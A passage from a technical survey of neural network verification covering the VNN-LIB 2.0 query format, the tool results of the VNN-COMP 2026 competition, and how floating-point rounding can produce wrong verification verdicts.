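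A compiler cannot detect this, because no formula turns a point in the box back into a sentence. Casadio and colleagues measure how often sentences of the wrong class fall inside verified boxes, and recommend reporting that rate alongside the share of boxes a verifier proves. Vehicle's developers acknowledge that their language is not easy to apply to text and images, where there is no clear definition of a correct answer.

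## VNN-LIB 2.0, December 2025 to 2026

VNN-LIB 2.0 is the first version of the query format with a full grammar, number types and a mathematical definition of what a query means. One query can now refer to several networks and to the values inside them, so users can check properties such as monotonicity without building a combined network.

Two master's students at the University of Western Australia, Ann Roy and Allen Antony, developed VNN-LIB 2.0 with Matthew Daggitt, who also works on Vehicle, and the original VNN-LIB team in Italy. In July 2025, Daggitt asked other researchers for feedback on a draft (*Request for comment on v2.0 of the VNNLIB standard*) and hoped that VNN-COMP would adopt it in 2026. The team released the standard in December 2025, and Roy and colleagues published the theory behind it in May 2026. VNN-COMP 2026 used both versions of the format.

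### The three parts of a query

A 2.0 file gives the version of VNN-LIB, then declares the networks, then lists the assertions. The version line starts with `vnnlib-version`, and tools can use it to detect files they are too old or too new to read. For the query y0 ≥ 1.1 on the example network, the rest of the file is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

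(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))

(assert (>= Y[0] 1.1))
```

The declaration introduces a network called f, whose input X and output Y each hold two numbers. The type `float32` is ONNX's name for 32-bit floating-point numbers, and `[2]` is the shape of the tensor. The robustness file for the digit classifier now needs only two declarations, one for the image and one for the scores, but it still needs as many pixel bounds as before.

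Indices start at 0, and each element reference needs one for every dimension. Many ONNX files have an extra first dimension of size 1, the batch dimension, which allows for processing several inputs at once. A two-element input then has shape `[1,2]`, and its second element is `X[0,1]`. Because every dimension has its own index, a reference no longer depends on whether a tool numbers an image's entries by rows or by columns.

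As before, the query doesn't name an ONNX file, and the user specifies which file belongs to f when starting the verifier. Variable names no longer have to match those in the ONNX file, because the verifier matches inputs and outputs by their order. Roy and colleagues did this so that queries keep working when re-exporting a network changes the names. But if a network has two inputs of the same type and shape, no check will detect that a query lists them in the wrong order.

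### What an assertion can contain

Assertions combine comparisons (`<`, `<=`, `>`, `>=`, `==` and `!=`) with `and` and `or`. Either side of a comparison can contain sums, differences and products of variables and constants. The language has no `not` or "if, then", but authors can usually express the same condition by replacing comparisons with their opposites. For example, "if x0 ≥ x1, then y0 ≤ x0" can be written as "x0 < x1 or y0 ≤ x0".

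Mixed and nonlinear conditions need no special notation:

```
(assert (> Y[0] X[0]))
(assert (> (* Y[0] Y[0]) Y[1]))
```

Ladner and colleagues count nonlinear operations among the additions in VNN-LIB 2.0, whereas Roy and colleagues write that both versions have the same arithmetic. They probably differ because version 1.0 was unclear. It took its multiplication sign from SMT-LIB, but without a grammar, it was unclear whether a product of two variables was allowed, whereas the 2.0 grammar clearly allows it.

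The cruise-control query of Teuber and colleagues, which no off-the-shelf verifier could take in 2024, is therefore a valid 2.0 query. If X[0] is the gap and X[1] its rate of change, then with B = 100 the condition 2B·p ≥ v² becomes

```
(assert (>= (* 200.0 X[0]) (* X[1] X[1])))
```

Constants have to be decimals. An author can avoid a fraction such as 1/3 by multiplying both sides by 3, but has to round a number such as π.

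### Several inputs and hidden values

VNN-LIB 1.0 assumed one input tensor and one output tensor. A 2.0 declaration can list any number of each, and they can have different types. In an example from Roy and colleagues, a network receives an image and ten numbers describing it. It returns a bounding box as 16-bit integers and 1,000 class scores as floating-point numbers.

Authors can now also name values inside the network. This query checks whether h0 and h1 can both be positive:

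```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-hidden H float32 [3] "relu_out")
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

; bounds on X as before

(assert (> H[0] 0.0))
(assert (> H[1] 0.0))
```

The verdict is unsat. The string `relu_out` is the ONNX file's name for the result of the Relu operator. The query must use this exact name, so exporting the network again can break a query with hidden values. Inputs and outputs no longer have this problem.

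Roy and colleagues suggest using hidden values to reason about attention mechanisms, or about the internal representation that an encoder passes to a decoder. The verifier still searches only over inputs, because the network computes H from the input, just as it computes Y.

### Two networks in one query

To check whether y1 can fall as x0 rises, the author declares the example network twice:

```
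(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))

(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input  U float32 [2])
  (declare-output V float32 [2]))

; both inputs lie in the unit square
(assert (and (>= X[0] 0.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= X[1] 0.0) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[0] 0.0) (<= U[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (>= U[1] 0.0) (<= U[1] 1.0)))

; only the first input rises
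(assert (>= U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))

; the second output falls
(assert (< V[1] Y[1]))
```

The verdict is unsat. If the last line is `(assert (< V[0] Y[0]))` instead, the query checks y0 and is sat.

Unlike the combined network that VNN-LIB 1.0 required, this query states the input region exactly and works with the ONNX file that people deploy.

The line `(equal-to f)` in the declaration of g means that f and g are the same file, not just two files that compute the same function. Their input and output declarations must also agree in shape and type. The line doesn't change the verdict, since the verifier would find the same counterexamples if the two identical networks were declared without it. But it gives the verifier the correspondence between their neurons, which a combined network hides. Roy and colleagues expect this to make verifiers much more efficient, but their paper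 contains no measurements.

The declaration `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. Suppose that retraining changes one weight of the example network, so that g computes

h0 = max(0, 0.9·x0 − x1)

and everything else stays the same. To check whether the two versions' first outputs can differ by 0.15 or more, the author replaces `equal-to` with `isomorphic-to` in the file above and changes the conditions after the bounds to:

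```
(assert (== U[0] X[0]))
(assert (== U[1] X[1]))
(assert (or (>= (- Y[0] V[0]) 0.15)
            (>= (- V[0] Y[0]) 0.15)))
```

The change can lower h0 by at most 0.1·x0, so the verdict is unsat. With a threshold of 0.05, the verdict is sat because, for example, the input (1, 0) gives outputs of 1 and 0.9.

Both kinds of declaration can refer only to an earlier network that has no such declaration itself. With three copies of a network, the second and third must both refer to the first. This rules out circular references. It doesn't limit what authors can state, because two networks that equal the first also equal each other.

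One network can also feed into another. The assertions `(== U[0] Y[0])` and `(== U[1] Y[1])` pass the output of f to g. They are easy to write, but a verifier that looks for counterexamples by choosing X and U independently will almost never satisfy them. It has to detect that U depends on X and compute U from X.

Four benchmarks in the 2026 competition were available only in the VNN-LIB 2.0 format, and their names match these features. Two are variants of ACAS Xu, one on isomorphic networks and one on monotonicity. The other two are a network with several kinds of input and a nonlinear cruise-control problem.

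### What a query means

A verifier receives a query and one ONNX file for each declared network. Roy and colleagues define the answer in terms of an assignment, which gives a value to every input of every network. Running the networks on an assignment produces all the hidden and output values, and each assertion is then true or false. In symbols, a query with declarations N and assertions A is sat for the files M if

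there exists X such that every a in A is true in Δ(N, M, X),

where X is the assignment and Δ(N, M, X) is the resulting table of values.

The query that checks whether y0 can fall is sat, because the assignment X = (0, 1) and U = (1, 1) makes all its assertions true. With these inputs, f gives Y = (1, 1) and g gives V = (0, 2). The first input rises from 0 to 1, the second is unchanged, and V[0] is less than Y[0].

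Under this definition, a file should contain the negation of the property, as in the competition. The 2023 paper left this unclear. Whoever writes the file still has to negate the property themselves.

A counterexample consists of input values only, because anyone can compute the rest by running the network. The competition's counterexample files were also supposed to list outputs, but some tools left them out or gave values that didn't match the network. In 2026 the organisers ignored the listed outputs and ran the networks themselves.

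### Network theories

The definition relies on "running the networks", but VNN-LIB queries depend on ONNX files for their networks, and ONNX has no formal definition of what its operators compute. SMT-LIB avoids this difficulty because each query contains the whole problem. A working group formed in 2024 to write a formal definition for part of ONNX, but as of 2026 it had not announced a release date. ONNX also keeps changing, and the VNN-LIB team didn't want to publish a new standard after every ONNX release.

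Roy and colleagues solve this with what they call a network theory, which is a description of a model format that contains just enough to give queries a meaning. For the query y0 ≥ 1.1, it has to settle the following:

- whether `float32` is a number type, and which numbers belong to it
- whether 1.1 is a valid constant of that type
- whether the file for f takes two such numbers and returns two
- which function from inputs to outputs the file computes
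- how to add, multiply and compare numbers of that type

For other queries, it also has to explain how to refer to hidden values and when two networks count as isomorphic.

The VNN-LIB standard defines everything else, such as indexing and the meaning of `and`. If a future ONNX release adds a new floating-point type, someone has to update the network theory, but the standard and existing queries can stay as they are. The same standard could also work with another model format, such as PyTorch's.

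Each version of ONNX's operator set, or "opset", has its own network theory. The ONNX file records its opset, so the query doesn't specify it. If the networks in a query use different opsets, the verifier should report an error, though the team is discussing how to relax this rule. A verdict depends on the versions of both VNN-LIB and ONNX, and Roy and colleagues note that people sometimes forget to record these versions.

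The approach makes VNN-LIB precise, but it does not do the same for ONNX. Until someone writes a complete network theory for an opset, any proof that a verifier is correct has to assume what the operators compute. That assumption is hardly controversial for Add and Relu on real numbers, but it is less obvious for convolution, or for the order in which a program adds thousands of rounded numbers.

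The team also wrote the whole standard in the theorem prover Agda to check that their definitions fit together, and published this formalisation as *VNNLIB 2.0* (2026). Researchers can use it to prove properties of programs that read or write queries, for example that a conversion to disjunctive normal form never changes a verdict. A full correctness proof of Vehicle's VNN-LIB compiler would also need a formal definition like this one. The formalisation doesn't by itself show that any existing parser or verifier follows the standard.

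### Number types and "real"

Every expression in an assertion has a number type, which comes from its variables. Both sides of a comparison must have the same type, and so must all the parts of a sum or product. Suppose that X and Y are declared as above and that another output, K, holds a single 32-bit integer:

| Assertion | Valid? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `(>= Y[0] 1.1)` | yes | 1.1 can be a `float32` constant |
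| `(>= K[0] 0.5)` | no | 0.5 is not an integer |
| `(>= Y[0] K[0])` | no | the types differ |
| `(>= X[2] 0.0)` | no | X has only the entries 0 and 1 |
| `(>= X 0.0)` | no | the index is missing |
| `(<= 0.0 1.0)` | no | no variable determines the type |

The last rule mostly matters to compiler writers, because a program that generates queries can easily produce a comparison between two constants, which it must then evaluate itself.

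The rule against mixing types also limits `isomorphic-to`. Isomorphic networks may use different number types, as when one is a compressed, lower-precision copy of the other. But no assertion can subtract or compare their outputs if one is `float32` and the other is `float16`. The query's author can instead compare each output with constants or add a conversion step to one of the networks.

With a floating-point type, a query is about the rounded calculations that a computer performs. Most verifiers instead treat networks as functions on real numbers, and the two can give different verdicts. Consider these assertions about the example network:

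```
(assert (== X[0] 1.0))
(assert (> X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= Y[1] 1.0))
```

Over the real numbers, y1 is 1 + x1, which is greater than 1, so the query is unsat. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives exactly 1, so the input (1, 0.00000001) is a counterexample and the query is sat.

Arithmetic inside an assertion follows the same rules. `(assert (== (* X[0] X[0]) 0.5))` is sat over the real numbers, because `X[0]` can be the square root of 0.5. No 32-bit float has a square that rounds to exactly 0.5, so the assertion is unsat with `float32`.

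Applying the floating-point types strictly would exclude many existing verifiers. Roy and colleagues wanted to avoid that, so the standard also has a type called `real`. Declaring every tensor as `real` allows the verifier to ignore rounding, which means its verdict may be wrong for the network as it runs. A query cannot combine `real` with other types. The ONNX file doesn't change, and its number types no longer matter as long as the shapes match.

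Formally, `real` is another use of network theories. Roy and colleagues start with the theory for an ONNX opset and replace all of its number types with the real numbers and each network's function with a version that doesn't round. The rest of the standard applies unchanged.

With floating-point types, a query can also miss a violation when the network outputs NaN ("not a number"), a special value that an overflowing calculation can produce. Under the usual rules, NaN < 1.1 and NaN ≥ 1.1 are both false. If the property is y0 < 1.1, an output of NaN therefore violates it, but the query `(>= Y[0] 1.1)` does not find the violation. Where this is a concern, the query writer can use `or` to add the condition `(!= Y[0] Y[0])`, since only NaN differs from itself.

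### What the language leaves out

VNN-LIB 2.0 has no quantifiers. Each query is satisfied if suitable inputs exist, so the language cannot express a property of the form "for every x there is a z", a limitation it shares with the compilers.

The only arithmetic operations in VNN-LIB 2.0 are addition, subtraction and multiplication. Query writers can often work around this limit. If y1 is positive, they can write y0/y1 ≥ 0.5 as y0 ≥ 0.5·y1, and the query about retraining used `or` to express an absolute difference. Sines and exponentials can't be rewritten this way, so the power-grid benchmark ml4acopf, for example, would still need the layers that compute its sines and cosines.

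A query also cannot refer to a whole tensor or a slice of one, so stating that two copies of an image classifier receive the same 784 pixels takes 784 equalities, one for each pixel. Queries still can't load a dataset, so tools such as Vehicle and CAISAR remain useful for generating the query files.

The only variables in a VNN-LIB 2.0 query are the inputs, outputs and hidden values of its declared networks. In principle, a query writer can add a free variable by declaring an extra network that returns its input unchanged. The verifier searches over that input too, so it can be used as the variable `U[0]` in a condition such as `(== X[0] (* U[0] U[0]))`. This requires an extra ONNX file and a verifier that supports multiple networks and products of variables.

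Roy and colleagues report that researchers have already proposed extensions, including the derivatives of networks and a standard format for proofs.

### How verifiers report what they accept

A verifier can follow the standard while supporting only part of it. Like SMT-LIB, the standard defines "logics", which are named parts of the language. For example, SMT-LIB's QF_LRA covers linear real arithmetic without quantifiers. A verifier's developers can declare support for only single networks and linear conditions, then add hidden values or products later.

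The standard also specifies a command line for starting verifiers, including a `supports` command that makes a verifier report its capabilities. A program such as Vehicle could use it to check whether a verifier accepts products before sending a query that contains them. The 2026 competition still used its own scripts, but Ladner and colleagues plan to switch to the standard command line and drop VNN-LIB 1.0 in 2027.

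The *VNN-LIB Solver Database* collects these reports. Developers submit an installation script for their verifier. An automated process installs the verifier, runs `supports`, records the answer and deletes the verifier again. Users can search the results with a small program called vnnfilter:

```
vnnfilter --arithmetic POLY --operators Conv
```

This looks for verifiers that accept polynomial arithmetic and networks with convolutions. Users can leave out any criterion they don't care about.

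The database contains what verifiers report about themselves, and the process does not test those reports on actual queries. A verifier that accepts products may still return "unknown" for every query that contains one. The search can rule out unsuitable verifiers, but users have to try the rest to learn which can solve a particular query.

Support for VNN-LIB 2.0 varied among tools in 2026. PyRAT's developers extended their tool to handle several inputs, several networks and more complex properties, while SobolBox, which mainly searches for counterexamples, read only VNN-LIB 1.0.

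### Parser libraries and the older form

Version 2.0 comes with a shared C++ library that reads a query and checks its types, with versions for Python and Julia. Ladner and colleagues also list an OCaml version. The announcement, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, gives three steps for upgrading a verifier: adding the library, adapting the code that traverses the property, and supporting the new command line. Daggitt planned to have a team of students help developers upgrade in early 2026.

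The second step can be small for verifiers that work with boxes and half-spaces, because the Python package from VNN-LIB can convert queries to that form. (Its version numbers are confusing: version 1.0 of the package reads VNN-LIB 2.0, and version 0.0.1 read VNN-LIB 1.0.) It first simplifies the arithmetic. For example,

```
(<= (- (* 2.0 (+ Y[0] Y[1])) Y[1]) 0.5)
```

becomes 2·y0 + y1 ≤ 0.5, a half-space with the coefficients 2 and 1. The package can then multiply out the "and"s and "or"s into disjunctive normal form and sort the conditions into input boxes and output half-spaces.

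Collecting terms like this is exact for `real`, but not always for floating-point types. For example, the condition x0 + x1 − x0 > 0 simplifies to x1 > 0. At the input (1, 0.00000001), the simplified condition is true, but the original is false in 32-bit arithmetic because x0 + x1 rounds to 1.

The older form also has no place for many of the things that 2.0 can express:

| Query on the example network | VNN-LIB 2.0 | Boxes and half-spaces |
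|---|---|---|
| y0 ≥ 1.1 | yes | yes |
| (x0 ≤ 0.2 or x0 ≥ 0.8) and y0 ≥ 0.9 | yes | yes, as two boxes |
| y0 > x0 | yes | no |
| y0 · y0 > y1 | yes | no |
| h0 > 0 and h1 > 0 | yes, with a hidden declaration | no |
| y0 falls as x0 rises | yes, with two networks | no |
| For every x there is a z with a higher y0 | no | no |

A verifier that reads 2.0 files only through this conversion accepts the new syntax but can't check any new kinds of property. To handle the four queries that fit only 2.0, its developers have to pass the new conditions to the algorithm. That may take little work for y0 > x0, but it usually takes more for products and pairs of networks.

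## Which queries verifiers solved in the 2026 competition

VNN-COMP 2026 provides the broadest evidence of what verifiers can currently check. In July 2026 the organisers ran 13 tools from 11 teams on 30 benchmarks, and Ladner and colleagues reported the results in November. The best tool solved 94% of the queries in the main track, but all of those queries also fit VNN-LIB 1.0. Only four benchmarks, with 200 queries, required version 2.0. For half of these 200 queries, the tools that succeeded answered sat, so they only had to find a counterexample rather than prove that none exists.

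### Machines, time limits and points

Each team chose one of three types of machine, which all cost the same to rent. Ten tools ran on a machine with 32 processors and a GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory. The other three tools, nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple, ran on a machine with 64 processors and no GPU.

The proposer of each benchmark set a time limit for each instance, and tools earned no extra points for finishing early. The limit was 116 seconds for an ACAS Xu instance, for example, and 20 seconds for a safeNLP instance. The rules allow each benchmark six hours in total, although LinearizeNN had 15 hours and ml4acopf had 11.5. The organisers measured each tool's startup time and extended its limits to compensate.

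The organisers rescaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100. The cersyve benchmark, with 12 instances, therefore counted as much as safeNLP, with 1,080.

Participants voted on which benchmarks to include. A benchmark entered the regular track if at least half of them voted for it, and the extended track if at least one did. This produced 24 regular and 6 extended benchmarks. All four benchmarks that required VNN-LIB 2.0 were in the extended track.

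Every regular-track benchmark came in both VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0. Tools could fall back to version 1.0, so a good result in that track does not show that a tool can read version 2.0. Ladner and colleagues don't list which tools used version 1.0, and the only gaps they mention are that SobolBox does not read version 2.0 files and that Agate lacked strict inequalities.

### The regular track

The 24 regular benchmarks contained 3,373 instances, and the highest possible score was 2,400.

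| Tool | Solved | Unsat | Sat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 878 | 898 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 1,000.5 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 632 | 1,045 | 984.5 |
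| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 665.3 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 799 | 759 | 650.3 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 683 | 695 | 489.3 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 204 | 355 | 450.8 |
| Agate | 254 | 254 | 0 | 0 |

The score rewards tools that handle many kinds of network. Bright, a new tool from the University of Kent, solved more instances than NNV but ranked below it. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks, while NNV entered 19.

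Verifiers handle ACAS Xu much better than in 2017, when Reluplex needed about four and a half days for its 41 proofs of φ1. In 2026 PyRAT proved φ1 for all 45 networks in under 3 seconds each, though on much newer hardware. Reluplex had timed out on φ7. That property is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances.

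α,β-CROWN left 209 instances unsolved in the whole track, and all but two of them come from image benchmarks. The number of parameters is a poor guide to which ones are hard:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | SuperSimple solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 823 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 186 | 92 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
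| MalBeWare | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 150 | 149 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 160 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 177 | 35 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 32 | 0 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGGNet16 is the largest network here, and α,β-CROWN solved all 18 of its instances. Some of these instances let only one pixel vary, so the region to check is very small. The TLL networks can also be large, but they have only two inputs, so a verifier can split the input region efficiently. The ViT networks are small vision transformers. Their attention layers contain softmax and other nonlinear operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU.

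On ViT, ACT returned unsat for all 200 instances, in under two seconds each, and received full marks because no tool produced a counterexample. This is surprising, since ACT solved only 49 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances. The benchmark's developers had removed most instances with counterexamples, and they warn that ViT may therefore not expose mistakes in verifiers. SobolBox's 204 unsat answers are not proofs, because the tool infers unsat from sampled inputs, as its developer acknowledges.

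### A simple baseline and an AI-written verifier

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, wrote SuperSimple as a baseline to show how much a basic method can achieve. It first searches for a counterexample by following gradients. If it finds none, it tries to prove the property with linear bounds, using the same library as α,β-CROWN. It never splits a query into cases.

The SuperSimple baseline solved 46% of the regular instances. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. A basic search therefore finds most of the counterexamples in these benchmarks, and branch and bound matters mainly for proofs. On MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers, SuperSimple solved one more instance than Vibecheck. Kaulen suggests that benchmarks this easy are of little use for measuring further progress.

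Vibecheck came second in its first year. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines published techniques, including bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets and integer programming, with a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".

Vibecheck matched or beat every other tool on 15 of the 24 regular benchmarks, compared with 21 for α,β-CROWN, which builds on a series of papers going back to 2018. The organisers recorded no incorrect results for Vibecheck. It shows that writing a competitive verifier no longer has to take years. However, Wehbe and Bak are experts who also work on nnenum, so it doesn't show what someone new to the field could build with the same coding agent.

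### How the choice of benchmarks affects the results

Almost two-thirds of the regular instances test local robustness, meaning that a network keeps its answer throughout a small region around one example. safeNLP contributes 1,080 of them, all for tiny sentence classifiers, and nine benchmarks on image classifiers and object detectors contribute another 1,075. The share of instances that a tool solves therefore mostly measures how well it handles local robustness. It is a weaker measure of how well the tool handles global properties such as those of ACAS Xu or cersyve, whose queries cover a network's whole state space.

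Developers of the tools also propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them with researchers at Northeastern University. On one of the seven, the drone-stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. No other tool proved any of them, and the best of the other tools found nine counterexamples. The competition report has nine authors, six of whom also worked on competing tools. The organisers publish the benchmarks, results and scoring scripts, so others can check the scores.

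Success rates can depend heavily on how developers select instances. For one benchmark, Kaulen trained six image classifiers and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each. With a limit of 1,000 seconds, it timed out on only 5% of the 60,000 properties. Kaulen then chose 60 properties for the competition, including 18 that had timed out. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 (63%), with an average limit of six minutes. Neither 95% nor 63% is a general success rate for networks of this kind.

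The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out easy cases, because its developers removed images for which plain linear bounds were enough for a proof. This is probably one reason SuperSimple proved nothing there.

Teams can also tune their tools to known benchmarks. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts. Many benchmarks had been available for much longer, as 15 of the 24 have a year from 2022 to 2024 in their names.

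NNV's developers choose a different approach for each benchmark. The α,β-CROWN team maintains a separate competition version and recommends the main version for all other purposes. NeuralSAT's developers report that their tool needs no tuning.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, teams in 2025 had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This gives some protection against tuning to individual queries, but teams could still prepare for the networks and the types of property. The same verifier may therefore perform worse with default settings on a new network. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

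### Changes since 2025

Eight teams submitted tools in 2025, and one withdrew. The other seven tools returned in 2026, and six new ones joined them: ACT, Agate, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple and Vibecheck.

| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 |
| CORA | 4 | 6 |
| NNV | 5 | 5 |
| nnenum | 6 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 |

The seven returning tools ranked in almost the same order as in 2025, but PyRAT overtook NeuralSAT and NNV overtook CORA. PyRAT's machine had a GPU in 2026 but not in 2025, which may partly explain its improvement.

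Total scores from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable. The regular track grew from 16 benchmarks to 24, which raised the highest possible score from 1,600 to 2,400. VGGNet16, ml4acopf and Relusplitter moved into it from the extended track. Some tools also attempted more benchmarks. CORA's developers list 9 for 2025 and 19 for 2026.

The main change for properties was the new query format, VNN-LIB 2.0. It came out on 14 December 2025, according to the *vnn-list* mailing list archive on Google Groups, so teams had about seven months to add support for it.

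### The four benchmarks that need VNN-LIB 2.0

Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of these four benchmarks when they published the report. The benchmarks' names and the number of networks in each suggest the following forms:

- **Nonlinear cruise control** has one network. Its queries probably contain products of variables, like y0 · y0 > y1 on the example network.
- **Monotonic ACAS Xu** has 31 networks. Each query probably declares the same network twice, like the query about whether y0 can fall as x0 rises.
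- **Isomorphic ACAS Xu** has 50 networks. Its queries probably compare two networks declared with `isomorphic-to`, like the example network before and after retraining.
- **Multimodal smart turn** has one network, which probably takes several input tensors with different kinds of data.

Several input tensors need a new declaration but no new kind of condition. If the example network took x0 and x1 as separate tensors, its declaration would be:

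```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  A float32 [1])
  (declare-input  B float32 [1])
  (declare-output Y float32 [2]))
```

The bounds would then apply to `A[0]` and `B[0]`, and a condition such as `(>= Y[0] 1.1)` would stay the same. Such a query can still be linear and normalized.

Each benchmark had 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Six tools solved at least one:

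| Tool | Nonlinear cruise control | Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Monotonic ACAS Xu | Multimodal smart turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 34 unsat, 16 sat | 46 unsat, 4 sat | 50 sat | 50 sat |
| Vibecheck | 32 unsat, 17 sat | 34 unsat, 4 sat | 50 sat | 50 sat |
| PyRAT | 32 unsat, 17 sat | 40 unsat | 50 sat | none |
| n2v | 23 unsat, 16 sat | none | none | none |
| NNV | 18 unsat, 1 sat | none | 50 sat | none |
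| CORA | none | 28 unsat, 4 sat | 47 sat | none |

The same six tools are the only ones ranked in the extended track, which also includes two benchmarks in both formats. α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, followed by Vibecheck with 574, PyRAT with 478, NNV with 271.3, n2v with 178 and CORA with 158.

Every answer on monotonic ACAS Xu and multimodal smart turn was sat. A tool can find a counterexample by running the networks on many inputs, without computing bounds. The results on these two benchmarks therefore show that tools can read the queries and search for violations, but they are no evidence that any tool can prove monotonicity for a network of this size. A more useful monotonicity benchmark would include some unsat queries.

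Verifiers did prove properties in the other two benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN proved 80 across both. On cruise control, α,β-CROWN answered all 50 instances and found 16 counterexamples, whereas Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. The organisers therefore accepted both sat and unsat for at least one instance, which their rule on rounding tolerances allows.

Roy and colleagues expect that declaring two networks as equal or isomorphic makes verification more efficient. The competition did not test this, because neither ACAS Xu benchmark has a version with merged networks for comparison.

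### The linear, normalized limit, tool by tool

In 2024 Teuber and colleagues wrote that off-the-shelf verifiers, such as nnenum and Marabou, support only linear, normalized queries. Results from the regular track cannot contradict this, because all of its queries also fit VNN-LIB 1.0 and many of the nonlinear calculations are inside the networks. Of the four benchmarks for version 2.0, only cruise control clearly goes beyond linear arithmetic. The queries in the two ACAS Xu benchmarks involve more than one network, but their comparisons can still be linear.

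The limit no longer holds for α,β-CROWN, which solved every instance of all four benchmarks, including 34 proofs on cruise control. It also does not hold for Vibecheck, which did not exist in 2024 and failed to solve one cruise-control instance and 12 isomorphic ones.

PyRAT also handles nonlinear conditions and pairs of networks. Its developers attribute this to its zonotopes, which can track how two networks depend on the same input. In the retraining example, the first ReLU receives x0 − x1 in one network and 0.9·x0 − x1 in the other. If both expressions use the same symbols, their difference is only 0.1·x0. Separate ranges, −1 to 1 and −1 to 0.9, would allow a difference of up to 2. PyRAT solved no queries on multimodal smart turn. Its developers report that it supports multiple inputs, so the obstacle may have been the network rather than the query.

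NNV and n2v both accept nonlinear queries, but their results are harder to interpret. Both rely mainly on star sets, which they check with linear programs, and a linear program cannot directly check a condition that contains a product. Yet NNV answered unsat on 18 cruise-control instances and n2v on 23, so they must have another way to handle products, perhaps by putting linear bounds on them. Both tools also include a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, and the competition report doesn't break down their answers by method, so it is unclear how many of their unsat answers are proofs.

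CORA solved instances with pairs of networks. Its developers did not list cruise control among its benchmarks, so the competition results don't show whether it supports nonlinear conditions.

The other seven tools, NeuralSAT, Bright, SuperSimple, ACT, nnenum, SobolBox and Agate, solved no instances in the extended track. Most of them did not enter these benchmarks, so this does not show that they couldn't have handled the queries. Marabou did not take part in the competition. The 2024 claim is out of date for several leading verifiers, but the competition did not test it for nnenum or Marabou, the two that Teuber and colleagues named.

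The results also give less evidence about how verifiers handle logic than about how they handle arithmetic, because Ladner and colleagues don't state whether the cruise-control benchmark keeps the nested "and"s and "or"s of the original query. Even if it does, tools could have split such queries beforehand.

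## Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

A correctly written query can still get a wrong verdict. The verifier's calculations may use real numbers while the network runs on rounded ones, the counterexample check may allow a small violation, or the verifier may have a bug. Ladner and colleagues' counts for the regular track of the 2026 competition add up to 1,135 results that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample, though 955 of them came from one tool with a known bug.

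### Exploiting the gap between real and rounded numbers

Most verifiers ignore the rounding that happens when a computer runs the network, and the type `real` in VNN-LIB 2.0 allows them to. This rounding depends on the number format and the order of the operations. With 32-bit floating-point numbers, for example, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0, because 2^24 + 1 rounds back to 2^24. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, or with the subtraction first, the result is 1.

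Such errors are usually tiny and matter only where a network is close to breaking its property. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed how to find such places. They trained one classifier on handwritten digits and one on small colour photographs, and checked robustness with MIPVerify, a complete verifier that passes the problem to the optimiser Gurobi. For each image they took three steps:

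1. They darkened the image until MIPVerify could only just prove robustness. Lowering the brightness factor by another 0.0000001 made the proof fail.
2. They used MIPVerify to find the input within the allowed distance at which the correct class had almost the smallest lead.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to patches of that input and kept those that reduced the lead, hoping that the network would eventually give a wrong answer.

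The third step works because accumulated rounding errors make the outputs jump around unpredictably, even when no ReLU switches between active and inactive.

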